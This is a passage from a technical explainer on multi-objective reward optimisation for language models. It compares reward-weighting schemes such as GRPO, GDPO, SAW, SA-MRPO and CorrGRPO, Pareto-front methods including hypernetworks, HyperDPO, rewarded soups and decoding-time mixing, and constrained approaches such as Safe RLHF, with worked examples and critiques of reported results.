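Sometimes one objective should have more influence than another. In the mathematics experiments, correctness probably matters more than length, so the obvious approach is to give length a smaller weight. Liu and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-parameter model. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 0.4 points with GRPO and 1.3 points with GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that share.

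A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose the model can answer a problem briefly, with probability $p_S$ of being right, or at length, with probability $p_L$. Ignoring normalisation, a short answer earns $p_S + w$ on average and a long one earns $p_L$, where $w$ is the weight on length. The long answer pays only if

$$p_L > p_S + w.$$

With a weight of 0.5, thinking for longer has to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points. Few problems are likely to meet that condition, so lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 changes little.

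GRPO can also make the length weight $w$ irrelevant. If all the responses to a prompt are wrong, the total reward is just $w$ times the length reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels $w$. A weight of 0.01 then produces the same advantages as a weight of 1. The training recipe in this experiment filtered out some uninformative groups, so this is at most part of the explanation.

Paying the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With this conditioned reward, a wrong answer earns nothing, a correct long answer earns 1 and a correct short answer earns $1 + w$. A long answer now pays if

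$$p_L > (1 + w)\, p_S.$$

If a short answer to a hard problem is right 10% of the time, a long one must be right more than 20% of the time to justify its length when $w = 1$. With the original reward and the same weight, no improvement in accuracy would have justified the longer answer. If a short answer to an easy problem is right 90% of the time, even a perfect long answer doesn't justify the extra length. The condition therefore relaxes the length limit mainly on problems where extra thinking helps.

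The results fit this account. With GDPO, the conditioned reward raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% measured before training. The share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3% on AIME, but only from 0.1% to 1.4% on the easier MATH problems. GRPO gained less from the same reward, reaching 53.3% on AIME with 29.2% of responses over the limit. Changing the weight on length had a steadier effect under the conditioned reward.

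Conditioning would also help with the failure in Lu and Jiang's experiments, where a short, clear and wrong answer could get a higher total than a correct one. It nearly gives correctness strict priority, which a later section covers. The drawback is that a group with no correct answers provides no signal about length.

### Saturation, training stage and correlation

Giving every reward equal influence can amplify differences that hardly matter. In an example from He and colleagues, one reward is nearly the same for every response, varying by only 0.05 either way, while another clearly identifies the best response. Normalising each reward separately turns the small fluctuations into advantages of ±1.41, close to the 1.73 that the best response gets from the informative reward. Noise in an objective the model already performs well on can therefore change which response ranks first.

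Their method, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), gives each reward a weight in proportion to its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, across the batch:

$$w_k \propto \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}.$$

A reward that most responses already earn has a high mean and varies little, so its weight falls. SAW can apply these weights to the raw rewards in GRPO or to the normalised rewards in GDPO.

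Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure the remaining room for improvement directly. Let $s_k$ be the average of reward $k$ over the batch, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible value and 1 the highest. Their method, SA-MRPO, multiplies the developer's weight for each normalised reward by

$$(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the method is the same as GDPO. A larger $\gamma$ shifts the update towards objectives further from their maximum.

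Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, leave the weights alone and change what GRPO divides by. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the covariances between its parts, so rewards with a large scale dominate GRPO's denominator. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation $c_{kl}$:

$$A_j = \frac{\sum_k \big(r_{k,j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sum_l c_{kl}}}.$$

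To compare the methods, suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time and meets the length limit 95% of the time. The two rewards are independent, equally weighted, and either 0 or 1, and every group of responses has these success rates. A reward's influence is the standard deviation it contributes to the advantages, and the table shows the influence of correctness divided by the influence of length. The last column repeats the calculation with a correct answer worth 10 points instead of 1.

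| Method | Correct answer earns 1 | Correct answer earns 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.25 | 22.5 |
| CorrGRPO | 2.25 | 22.5 |
| MO-GRPO and GDPO | 1 | 1 |
| SAW with GDPO | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| SAW with GRPO | 12 | 120 |

When both rewards are binary (0 or 1), GRPO gives less influence to a nearly saturated reward, because it varies less. GDPO removes that difference, while SAW and SA-MRPO restore it and make it larger. If the binary rewards are also independent, SAW with GRPO gives them the same relative influence as SA-MRPO with $\gamma = 1$, since $\sigma_k^2 / \mu_k = 1 - \mu_k$. However, SAW with GRPO depends on the rewards' units, because it multiplies the raw rewards.

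SAW also depends on where each reward's scale starts, because adding a constant to a reward changes its mean but not its standard deviation. Ratings with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 have a coefficient of variation of 0.25, but subtracting 1 from every rating raises it to 0.33. He et al. acknowledge this and shift each reward so that its lowest possible value is close to zero.

SA-MRPO relies on an assumption similar to GradNorm's, that an objective far from its maximum can still improve. Wang and colleagues note that this may be false. A reward that can never average more than 0.6, because some problems are too hard or some labels are wrong, keeps a large weight indefinitely. SA-MRPO also doesn't protect an objective once the model has mastered it. Suppose a response gains 1.5 on a reward that is 95% saturated and loses 0.5 on one that is 40% saturated. Its total advantage is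 positive under GDPO but negative under SA-MRPO when $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.44.

CorrGRPO doesn't change the relative influence of the rewards, because it divides every advantage in a group by the same number. With a single reward, this number is 1, so the method is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. With several rewards, the division changes how much each prompt counts. For two rewards with a correlation of −0.9, the denominator is 0.45, compared with 1.95 for a correlation of 0.9. The same difference in total reward therefore produces advantages 4.4 times as large when the rewards conflict. It is unclear whether a model should learn most from such prompts.

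Wang and colleagues provide the broadest comparison. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to answer correctly and briefly, with two or three runs per method, and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 49.9% | 856 |

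This is the best independent evidence for GDPO, which was 9.4 points more accurate than GRPO and gave much shorter responses. SA-MRPO was the only method to beat the untrained model on average, but its lead of 2.1 points is no larger than the standard deviation across its runs. It beat SAW by 2.5 points, with a similar spread. Every method greatly reduced accuracy on AIME. SA-MRPO did best with 28.3%, compared with 50.0% before training.

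SA-MRPO's gains over GDPO are hard to interpret because its responses were also longer. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues raised average accuracy from 22.8% to 26.6% while average length rose from 333 to 459 tokens. GDPO with a smaller fixed weight on length might have produced the same increases. On code, SA-MRPO passed more tests than GDPO on three of four benchmarks, but its programs crashed or failed to compile at least as often on all four.

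SAW's speed is a stronger argument for it than its scores. On tool calling, it improved on GRPO and GDPO by 0.1 to 1.0 points, but He and colleagues averaged over repeated evaluations, which doesn't capture the variation between training runs. It did about as well as dynamic reward weighting, which needs a gradient for each objective. For the 3-billion-parameter model, a GRPO step took 119 seconds by itself, 122 with SAW, and 344 with dynamic reward weighting.

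Scale may also partly explain the slow learning that SAW reports. In the tool-calling runs, correctness improved first, and the format reward barely moved until correctness had levelled off. He and colleagues attribute this to objectives being learned at different speeds. But correctness also had six times the range of the format reward, so GRPO would have favoured it from the start. Training with both rewards on the same range would help separate the two explanations.

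Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO on programming with seven rewards, including passing all tests, running without errors and running faster than a reference solution. Averaged over four benchmarks, it solved more problems than GRPO at every model size, by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points. The largest difference was at 7 billion parameters, where CorrGRPO solved 51.5% and GRPO solved 47.3%. GDPO was within 0.2 points of GRPO at the three smaller sizes and 1.6 points ahead at the largest.

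These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the correlations. CorrGRPO also drops the division by the total reward's standard deviation, which changes the size of the updates and which prompts influence them most. A more informative comparison would use GRPO without that division as the baseline. It would also tune the learning rate for each method, because CorrGRPO's advantages grow when the developer multiplies all the rewards by the same number.

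## Producing many trade-offs from one training effort

A developer may not know before training how much helpfulness to give up for harmlessness, or may want to offer different balances to different customers. With a weighted sum, each balance requires a separate training run, and a coarse set of weights can miss the useful ones, as in the household chemicals example. Several methods are therefore designed to produce many trade-offs from one or a few runs.

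### Hypervolume

Comparing these methods requires a score for a whole set of models. The usual choice is hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that at least one model in the set equals or beats, bounded by a chosen reference point. With two objectives, each model covers the rectangle between the reference point and its scores, and the hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover together.

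The imaginary models P, Q and S from the first section scored (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9). With a reference point of (0, 0), P covers an area of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Q adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 that P doesn't cover, and S adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the hypervolume is 0.55. Model R, at (0.5, 0.6), would add nothing because it lies inside Q's rectangle. The measure rewards both good scores and a wide spread of trade-offs. In *Hypervolume Maximization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues show that learning the complete set of Pareto optimal solutions is equivalent to maximising the hypervolume.

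The choice of reference point can change which set has the larger hypervolume. Measured from (0, 0), Q alone has a hypervolume of 0.42, while P and S together have 0.39. Measured from (−1, −1), Q has 2.72 and the pair has 3.19, because extreme models add more hypervolume when the reference point is farther away. In *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2020) chose a different reference point for each experiment because the point has to bound every solution. Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

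Hypervolume also does not measure whether users get the trade-off they requested. A system would get the same score if it gave the most harmless model to users who asked for helpfulness and the most helpful model to users who asked for harmlessness. Navon and colleagues therefore also measured how closely the losses matched the requested preference.

### Pareto MTL and hypernetworks

Pareto MTL, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains one network for each of several regions of the objective space. Unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_K$ fan out from the origin, and the losses $L$ of network $k$ have to stay closer in angle to $u_k$ than to any other vector:

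$$(u_j - u_k)^\top L(\theta) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } j.$$

For example, with the vectors (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1), losses of 2 and 1 have inner products of 2, 2.12 and 1, so they belong to the middle vector's region. At each step, the method looks for an update that lowers every loss and also moves the network away from any boundary it has crossed or nearly reached. On the synthetic problem with a concave front, ten runs of MGDA ended in the middle of the front, while ten runs of Pareto MTL spread out along it, although each trade-off still required a separate run.

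Navon and colleagues avoid the separate runs by training a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. It takes a preference vector $r$ and returns parameters $\theta = h(r; \phi)$. Each training step draws a random $r$, generates the corresponding network, measures its losses on a batch of data and updates $\phi$ to reduce

$$\sum_i r_i L_i\big(h(r; \phi)\big).$$

This version can do no better than a weighted sum on a non-convex front. A second version aims for the point where $r_1 L_1 = \dots = r_m L_m$, the condition that Tchebycheff scalarisation usually produces if the ideal losses are zero. Navon and colleagues report that training took roughly as long as training a model for a single point on the front, and was 10 to 50 times faster than methods that train a separate model for each preference.

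Hypernetworks are hard to use with language models because of their size. If a hypernetwork's last layer turned 100 features into the 7 billion weights of a language model, that layer alone would have 700 billion parameters. Generating the weights in chunks reduces the number of parameters, and Navon and colleagues scaled their method to ResNet18, but that image network is tiny compared with a language model.

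The table shows what it would take to produce 11 trade-offs between two objectives using methods that are more practical for language models. A specialist here is a model trained on only one of the objectives.

| Approach | Training runs | Models that run for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Train separately on each weighted sum | 11 | 1 |
| Give the preference vector to one model as an input | 1 | 1 |
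| Train several output heads together | 1, with 11 heads | 1 |
| Average the weights of two specialists | 2 | 1 |
| Mix the probabilities of two specialists | 2 | 2 |

### Giving the preference vector to the model

HyperDPO keeps the random preference vectors of the hypernetwork but gives them to the language model as an input. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *COS-DPO*, the later name for HyperDPO, sample weights $w$ at each step and minimise

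$$\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\sum_j w_j\, L_j\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, w)\big)\Big],$$

where $L_j$ is the DPO loss on the human preferences for objective $j$. A transformer expects tokens, so the numbers in $w$ need to reach it in another form. Two small networks convert $w$ into two matrices, whose product rescales a block of eight trainable vectors. The model reads this block before the prompt. A user can then change $w$ without retraining.

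Ren and colleagues tested this on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 83,400 response pairs judged separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They calculated hypervolume from the DPO losses of 11 models or settings, with a reference point of (1.1, 1.1). The last row, which is added to their results, gives the hypervolume of an unchanged model. Its DPO loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ on both objectives, so its hypervolume is $(1.1 - 0.693)^2 \approx 0.166$.

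| Method | Hypervolume, GPT-2 | Training time, GPT-2 | Hypervolume, Alpaca-7B | Training time, Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weighted sums | 0.177 | 4.2 hours | 0.169 | 26.2 hours |
| Averaged weights | 0.184 | 0.8 hours | 0.143 | 4.8 hours |
| HyperDPO | 0.194 | 0.4 hours | 0.169 | 2.4 hours |
| Unchanged model | 0.166 | none | 0.166 | none |

The training times are in a ratio of about 11 to 2 to 1, which matches the number of runs. HyperDPO also had the best hypervolume on GPT-2. It's surprising that one model with a variable input beat 11 models that each learned a single trade-off. Ren and colleagues suggest that HyperDPO is less prone to overfitting, though it's also possible that the separate models needed different training settings.

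The Alpaca result is much weaker evidence. Compared with the unchanged model, HyperDPO and the separate runs were only 2% better, and the averaged weights were worse. The plot axes for this model extend to 1.2, so some of the more extreme models may also fall outside the reference point and not be counted. A DPO loss measures how well a model ranks existing responses, so these results don't show how helpful or harmless its own responses were.

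Rewards-in-Context, another method from 2024, turns the problem into supervised learning, as Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) describe in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*. Reward models score every response in the training data, and the scores go into the prompt. The language model learns to produce each response given the question and that response's scores, so even a poor response is a useful example of what a low score means. After training, the prompt contains the scores the user wants.

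This requires a rule for turning preferences into target scores. With $J$ objectives, any objective with a weight of at least $1/J$ gets the maximum score as its target, and the targets for the others fall in proportion to their weights. If there are two objectives and scores run from 0 to 1, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become targets of 1 and 0.4, and equal weights become targets of 1 and 1. For a question about baking bread, there is probably a response that scores 1 on both objectives. For the question about household chemicals, none of the three responses scores close to 1 on both, so the model has to extrapolate, and the method does not determine how it will compromise.

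### Training a set of policies to maximise hypervolume

HaM, the method that Mukherjee and colleagues propose, doesn't take a preference vector at all. It trains a fixed number of policies to have a large hypervolume together, and the user picks one afterwards. If policy $k$ scores $a_k$ on the first objective and $b_k$ on the second, the hypervolume of two policies is

$$a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 - \min(a_1, a_2)\,\min(b_1, b_2).$$

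The last term subtracts the area the two rectangles share. For P and S it gives 0.27 + 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.39, as before. Maximising this expression pushes each policy towards better scores and pushes the two policies apart.

When one policy dominates the other, the formula gives the dominated policy no gradient of its own. The dominated policy's rectangle is the shared area, so its terms cancel and a small change to its scores doesn't affect the hypervolume. The exact formula also becomes slow to compute with many policies because it has a term for every non-empty subset of them: 31 terms for 5 policies and about a million for 20. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest a random approximation for larger sets but didn't need it for their experiments, which used five policies.

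The five policies share every layer of one network except the last, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each possible token. With 4,096 internal features and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each extra policy adds about 205 million parameters, so it takes far less space than an extra model with billions of parameters.

HaM's scores do not come from responses that the policies generate. For each objective, HaM uses the log-probability of the responses in a dataset, weighted by their reward:

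$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_j(x, y)\, \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

For a single prompt, the policy that maximises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to its frequency in the data times its reward. If two responses are equally common and have rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, this policy produces the worse one 40% of the time. RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$ would produce it less than 5% of the time if the reference model makes the two equally likely.

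Mukherjee and colleagues compared HaM with Rewards-in-Context and with separate runs on weighted sums of HaM's scores. They used models of 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters, and also trained the smaller one further on its own responses. Across four sets of objectives, HaM's front dominated a baseline's front in 16 of 24 comparisons. It did best on harmlessness and humour, where it dominated both baselines in every setting. On helpfulness and harmlessness, it dominated both baselines on the small model, only the weighted sums on the large model, and neither on the small model after further training.

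However, these fronts mix the trade-off between objectives with differences in prompt difficulty. Mukherjee and colleagues divided 200 prompts into clusters, and each point on a front is the average score of one policy on one cluster. Any policy can score well on both objectives on a cluster of easy, innocent questions, and the resulting point would then dominate points from harder clusters. A better test would compare all the policies on the same prompts.

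Evolutionary algorithms can also produce a finite set of trade-offs. *EvoPref*, by Guo, Wu and Yiu, keeps a population of LoRA adapters and selects among them with NSGA-II, an older algorithm that sorts candidates into layers by dominance. In the first section's example, P, Q and S would form the first layer and R the second, so NSGA-II would discard R first. Navon and colleagues found that algorithms of this type failed to reach meaningful solutions on their larger problems. Evolving only small adapters leaves fewer parameters to search, but every candidate still has to generate responses before the algorithm can score it.

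### Averaging the weights of specialists

Rewarded soups need no preference vectors during training. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tune one copy of a model on each reward, starting from the same weights, and then average the resulting parameters:

$$\theta_w = \sum_i w_i\, \theta_i.$$

The result is a single model of the usual size, and changing the trade-off only requires a new average. A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so there is no general reason why this should work. In simple cases it works perfectly. If each reward is $R_i(\theta) = -\|\theta - \theta_i\|^2$, setting the gradient of the weighted sum to zero gives

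$$-2\sum_i w_i\,(\theta - \theta_i) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \quad \theta = \sum_i w_i\, \theta_i.$$

The averaged model is exactly the one that training on the weighted sum of the rewards would produce. If one reward falls off more steeply than another, but each falls off equally in all directions, the optimum is still an average of the specialist models, though with different weights.

Averaging does badly when the rewards depend on different parameters. Consider

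$$R_1 = -\big[10(x - 1)^2 + y^2\big], \qquad R_2 = -\big[x^2 + 10(y - 1)^2\big].$$

The specialists are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). $R_1$ depends strongly on $x$ and $R_2$ depends strongly on $y$, so a good compromise sets each parameter close to the value preferred under the reward that depends on it most. With equal weights, the optimum satisfies $10(x - 1) + x = 0$, so $x = 10/11$ and, by symmetry, $y = 10/11$. Both rewards are then −0.91. The average of the specialists is (0.5, 0.5), where both rewards are $-(2.5 + 0.25) = -2.75$. No other weighted average of the two specialists has a higher equally weighted sum of rewards.

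Rame and colleagues prove a bound on this loss for two rewards of this quadratic form. The bound depends on the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures along any parameter. That ratio is 10 here, which gives a bound of 1.84. This is exactly the gap between −0.91 and −2.75, so no tighter bound holds in general. If the ratio were 2, the gap would be only 0.08.

Rame and colleagues state two working hypotheses. The first is that an averaged model scores at least as well on each reward as the average of the specialists' scores. This holds in the example, where the specialists score 0 and −11 on $R_1$, an average of −5.5, and the averaged model scores −2.75. The second hypothesis is that the averaged models are Pareto optimal, which is false in the example. A front that lies above the straight line between two specialists therefore supports the first hypothesis but is little evidence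 for the second. Testing the second requires a comparison with models trained on the weighted sum.

Part of the loss in this example occurs because averaging halves each specialist's change. If both specialists started from (0, 0), adding their changes would give (1, 1), where each reward is −1, close to the best possible. But adding overshoots when both specialists have made the same change. If both had moved to (1, 0), the sum would be (2, 0).

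### Why a shared starting model helps

Networks that start from different random weights can compute the same function with their units in a different order. Let $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ be $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. A network with two hidden units can compute $f(x) = x$ as

$$f(x) = 1 \cdot \mathrm{relu}(1 \cdot x) + (-1) \cdot \mathrm{relu}(-1 \cdot x).$$

Swapping the two units doesn't change the function, but it changes the input weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), and the output weights in the same way. Averaging the original and swapped networks makes every weight zero, so the result always outputs zero even though both networks are perfect.

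Fine-tuning two copies of the same pretrained model largely avoids this because each unit starts with the same role in both, and fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short distance. A quadratic also approximates each reward reasonably well over a short distance, which is the assumption behind the bound above. Longer training could move the specialists too far apart, but averaging still worked well when Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training steps for news summaries and image captions.

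LoRA adapters need some care, because each one changes a weight matrix by a product $BA$. Averaging the $B$s and the $A$s separately gives

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big(B_1 A_1 + B_2 A_2 + B_1 A_2 + B_2 A_1\big),$$

which contains two products that neither specialist learned. Averaging the two products avoids the problem.

### How well averaging works in practice

Rame and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on pairs of reward models. On two summarisation datasets, they compared averaging the weights from only two training runs with doing many separate runs on weighted sums of the rewards. Their version of hypervolume measures the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower values are better. Averaging scored 8% worse than the separate runs on news summaries (0.367 compared with 0.340) and 1% better on Reddit summaries (1.176 compared with 1.186).

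Most of these pairs of rewards had similar aims. For summaries, one reward model focused on completeness and the other on factual accuracy. For several other tasks, both reward models judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how they were built. Averaging did worse with more strongly opposed rewards. In image captioning, training on the weighted sum beat averaging when one of the two metrics was METEOR, an outlier whose specialist did worse on the other metrics. In image generation, results got worse when Rame and colleagues added a reward that was inversely related to image quality. They acknowledge that averaging is likely to do worse with fully opposed rewards, partly because the specialists end up further apart.

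Helpfulness and harmlessness are a harder test for averaging. In Ren and colleagues' results, shown in the earlier table, averaging beat the separate runs on GPT-2 but clearly lost to them on Alpaca-7B. Those specialists were trained with DPO, so the failure may not carry over to reinforcement learning. A developer averaging a helpful specialist and a harmless one should compare the result with at least one model trained on both objectives.

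All of these models are also much weaker than current ones. Larger networks might be easier to average because their specialists' changes could overlap less. Rame and colleagues mention this possibility from earlier work but did not test it.

### Mixing probabilities while generating

Decoding-time mixing leaves the specialists' weights alone and combines their output probabilities. This has a firmer basis in theory than averaging weights. Suppose each specialist $\pi_i$ is the KL-penalised optimum for its reward $r_i$. Raising the closed form for each specialist to the power $w_i$ and multiplying gives

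$$\prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\sum_i w_i}\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x, y)\Big).$$

The weights sum to one, so the right-hand side is the optimal policy for the weighted sum of rewards, apart from the normalising constant. Two specialists are therefore enough to produce the optimum for any weights, provided both are optimal and share a reference model and $\beta$.

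The method can correct for differences in the specialists' penalties. If specialist $i$ used $\beta_i$ and the developer wants a common $\beta$, specialist $i$ gets the exponent $a_i = w_i \beta_i / \beta$, and the reference model gets $1 - \sum_i a_i$. For example, if two equally weighted specialists used 0.1 and 0.2 and the target is 0.1, their exponents are 0.5 and 1. The reference model's exponent is then −0.5, so the mixture divides by the square root of the reference probability. HyperDPO uses the same relationship with a single policy to change $\beta$ after training. To double $\beta$, it gives the trained policy and the reference model an exponent of 0.5 each.

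These formulas apply to whole responses, and there are far too many possible responses to calculate the product for each. In practice, a developer would mix the probabilities of the next token, sample one, and repeat:

$$q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{1}{Z(y_{<t})} \prod_i \pi_i(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{w_i}.$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The exact mixture has one normalising constant for the whole response, whereas this procedure divides by a different $Z$ at every token. $Z$ is 1 when the specialists agree about the next token and smaller when they disagree, so dividing by it makes responses on which they disagree more likely than they are under the exact mixture.

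For example, suppose both specialists begin with opening U half the time and V the other half. After U, the helpful specialist gives a full answer 99% of the time and refuses the other 1%, while the harmless specialist does the reverse. After V, both always give the same partial answer. The table shows the result of mixing them with equal weights.

| Response | Helpful specialist | Harmless specialist | Exact mixture | Token-by-token mixture |
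|---|---|---|---|---|
| U, then a full answer | 49.5% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 25% |
| U, then a refusal | 0.5% | 49.5% | 8.3% | 25% |
| V, then a partial answer | 50% | 50% | 83.4% | 50% |

The exact mixture strongly favours the response that is likely under both specialists. The token-by-token mixture can't distinguish the two responses by their openings, because the specialists' probabilities diverge only later. Correcting this would require estimating, for each possible next token, how closely the specialists' probabilities would match over everything that could follow.

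Mixing also needs every specialist to run for every token, so two specialists double the computation for each response. Averaging the weights can be seen as a cheaper approximation to the same thing. If the specialists are close enough that each token's logit is roughly linear in the parameters, then the averaged model's logits are the average of the specialists' logits. Turning averaged logits into probabilities gives

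$$\frac{e^{\sum_i w_i z_i(y_t)}}{\sum_{v} e^{\sum_i w_i z_i(v)}} \propto \prod_i \pi_i(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{w_i},$$

where $z_i(v)$ is specialist $i$'s logit for token $v$. This is the token-by-token mixture, at the cost of running one model. It has the same problem with late disagreement, and an additional error when the specialists are far apart. In their image captioning experiments, Rame and colleagues found that combining the specialists' predictions did better than averaging their weights, at twice the cost of generating each caption.

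## Constraints and priorities in place of trade-offs

A weighted sum fixes how much gain in one objective makes up for a loss in another. With equal weights, one more point of helpfulness always makes up for one less point of harmlessness, however harmful the model already is. A developer might instead want the model to meet a minimum level of harmlessness regardless of how helpful it is, or want harmlessness to come first no matter how much helpfulness is lost.

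### Limits, priorities and goals

MOO has three long-established ways to express such demands:

- The ε-constraint method maximises one objective and sets a limit on each of the others.
- Lexicographic order ranks the objectives by importance. It compares solutions on the first objective and uses the next one only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second.
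- Goal programming sets a target for each objective and minimises the total shortfall, with or without weights.

The table compares these methods on the four imaginary models from the first section. It uses 0.5 as both the limit and the goal for harmlessness, and 0.9 as the goal for helpfulness.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Meets the limit | Total shortfall from the goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
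| P | 0.9 | 0.3 | no | 0.2 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.7 | yes | 0.3 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.6 | yes | 0.4 |
| S | 0.2 | 0.9 | yes | 0.7 |

The ε-constraint method selects Q, the most helpful model that meets the limit. Lexicographic ordering, with harmlessness ranked first, selects S. Goal programming selects P, because P's helpfulness outweighs its failure to reach the harmlessness goal.

Each method can fail in a different way. If the limit were 0.95, no model would meet it and the ε-constraint method would have no solution, while goal programming would still select a model. But if its goals are too low, goal programming gives no reason to improve further. With goals of 0.5 and 0.6, Q and R both have a shortfall of zero, although Q dominates R. Lexicographic order would choose S over a new model at (0.8, 0.89), giving up 0.6 points of helpfulness for 0.01 points of harmlessness. With a tolerance that treats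 models within 0.02 of the best harmlessness score as tied, it would choose the new model.

The ε-constraint method can also reach solutions that a weighted sum misses. Every Pareto optimal solution is optimal when the limits are set to its own scores on all objectives but one, because any solution that met those limits and did better on the remaining objective would dominate it. In the household chemicals example, the full answer A scored (1, 0), the refusal B scored (0, 1) and the vague warning C scored (0.4, 0.4). No weights select C, but maximising helpfulness with a minimum harmlessness of 0.4 for each response does.

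If the limit applies only to average harmlessness, a policy can instead give the full answer 60% of the time and refuse otherwise. This policy also averages 0.4 on harmlessness, with an average of 0.6 on helpfulness.

### How a multiplier enforces a limit

Let $J_R(\pi)$ be a policy's average helpfulness reward, minus any KL penalty, and $J_C(\pi)$ its average harm. The developer wants to maximise $J_R$ while keeping $J_C$ at or below $d$. This is equivalent to

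$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and increasing $\lambda$ lowers the expression without bound. If the policy meets the limit, the lowest value is $J_R(\pi)$. So the policy that maximises this lowest value has the highest $J_R$ of all policies that meet the limit.

The Lagrangian method works on both variables in turn. It improves the policy for the current multiplier $\lambda$, then updates the multiplier:

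$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\!\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the policy's cost $J_C$ is above the limit $d$ and falls while it is below. For a given $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is constant, so the policy step maximises $J_R - \lambda J_C$, a weighted sum whose weight is learned during training.

The constrained optimum is guaranteed to maximise such a sum if the problem is convex and some policy does strictly better than the limit (Slater's condition). The argument is the same as for weighted sums, and the slope of the separating line gives $\lambda$. Without convexity, the method can miss the constrained optimum, just as weighted sums can miss points on the Pareto front.

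Suppose the reference model gives a full answer or a refusal with equal probability. The full answer has reward 1 and harm 1, the refusal has 0 for both, $\beta = 0.1$, and the limit on average harm is 0.1. The closed form for RLHF gives the full answer a probability of $\sigma((1 - \lambda)/0.1)$. At $\lambda = 0$ the policy almost always answers in full, so the multiplier rises. Average harm meets the limit at $\lambda \approx 1.22$, where the policy answers in full 10% of the time. A fixed weight of 1.22 on harm would produce the same policy.

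However, a developer would struggle to guess the weight of 1.22 in advance, whereas people can discuss a limit of "at most one full answer in ten" before training. The limit also still works if the reward is rescaled. If the helpfulness reward were ten times as large, a fixed weight of 1.22 would let the policy answer in full practically every time, but the Lagrangian method would raise the multiplier to 10.2 and keep the share of full answers at 10%.

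The final multiplier measures the rate at which relaxing the limit would raise the objective. In the original example, relaxing the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 would raise the objective by about 0.012. If a policy would meet the limit anyway, the multiplier falls to zero and training concentrates on helpfulness.

A limit does need a harm score with a fixed zero, which reward models trained only on comparisons lack.

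### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this method to RLHF. Their crowdworkers labelled each response as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness data trained a cost model $C$, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(C(y_1) - C(y_2)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_1 C(y_1)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_2 C(y_2)\big),$$

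where $y_1$ is the more harmful response and $s_i$ is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two fix the zero at the boundary between safe and harmful. A cost of 3 corresponds to an estimated 95% chance that the response is harmful, and a cost of −3 to a 5% chance.

Dai and colleagues first required $C \le 0$ for every possible response. Because that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they instead limited the average cost, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. They updated the logarithm of the multiplier $\lambda$ to keep $\lambda$ positive, and divided each policy update by $1 + \lambda$ so that the weights on reward and cost always summed to one.

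Over three rounds, the share of Alpaca-7B's responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human evaluations, its Elo rating, a score based on pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. The constraint alone can't explain these improvements, because each round also used new preference data, and from the second round the researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

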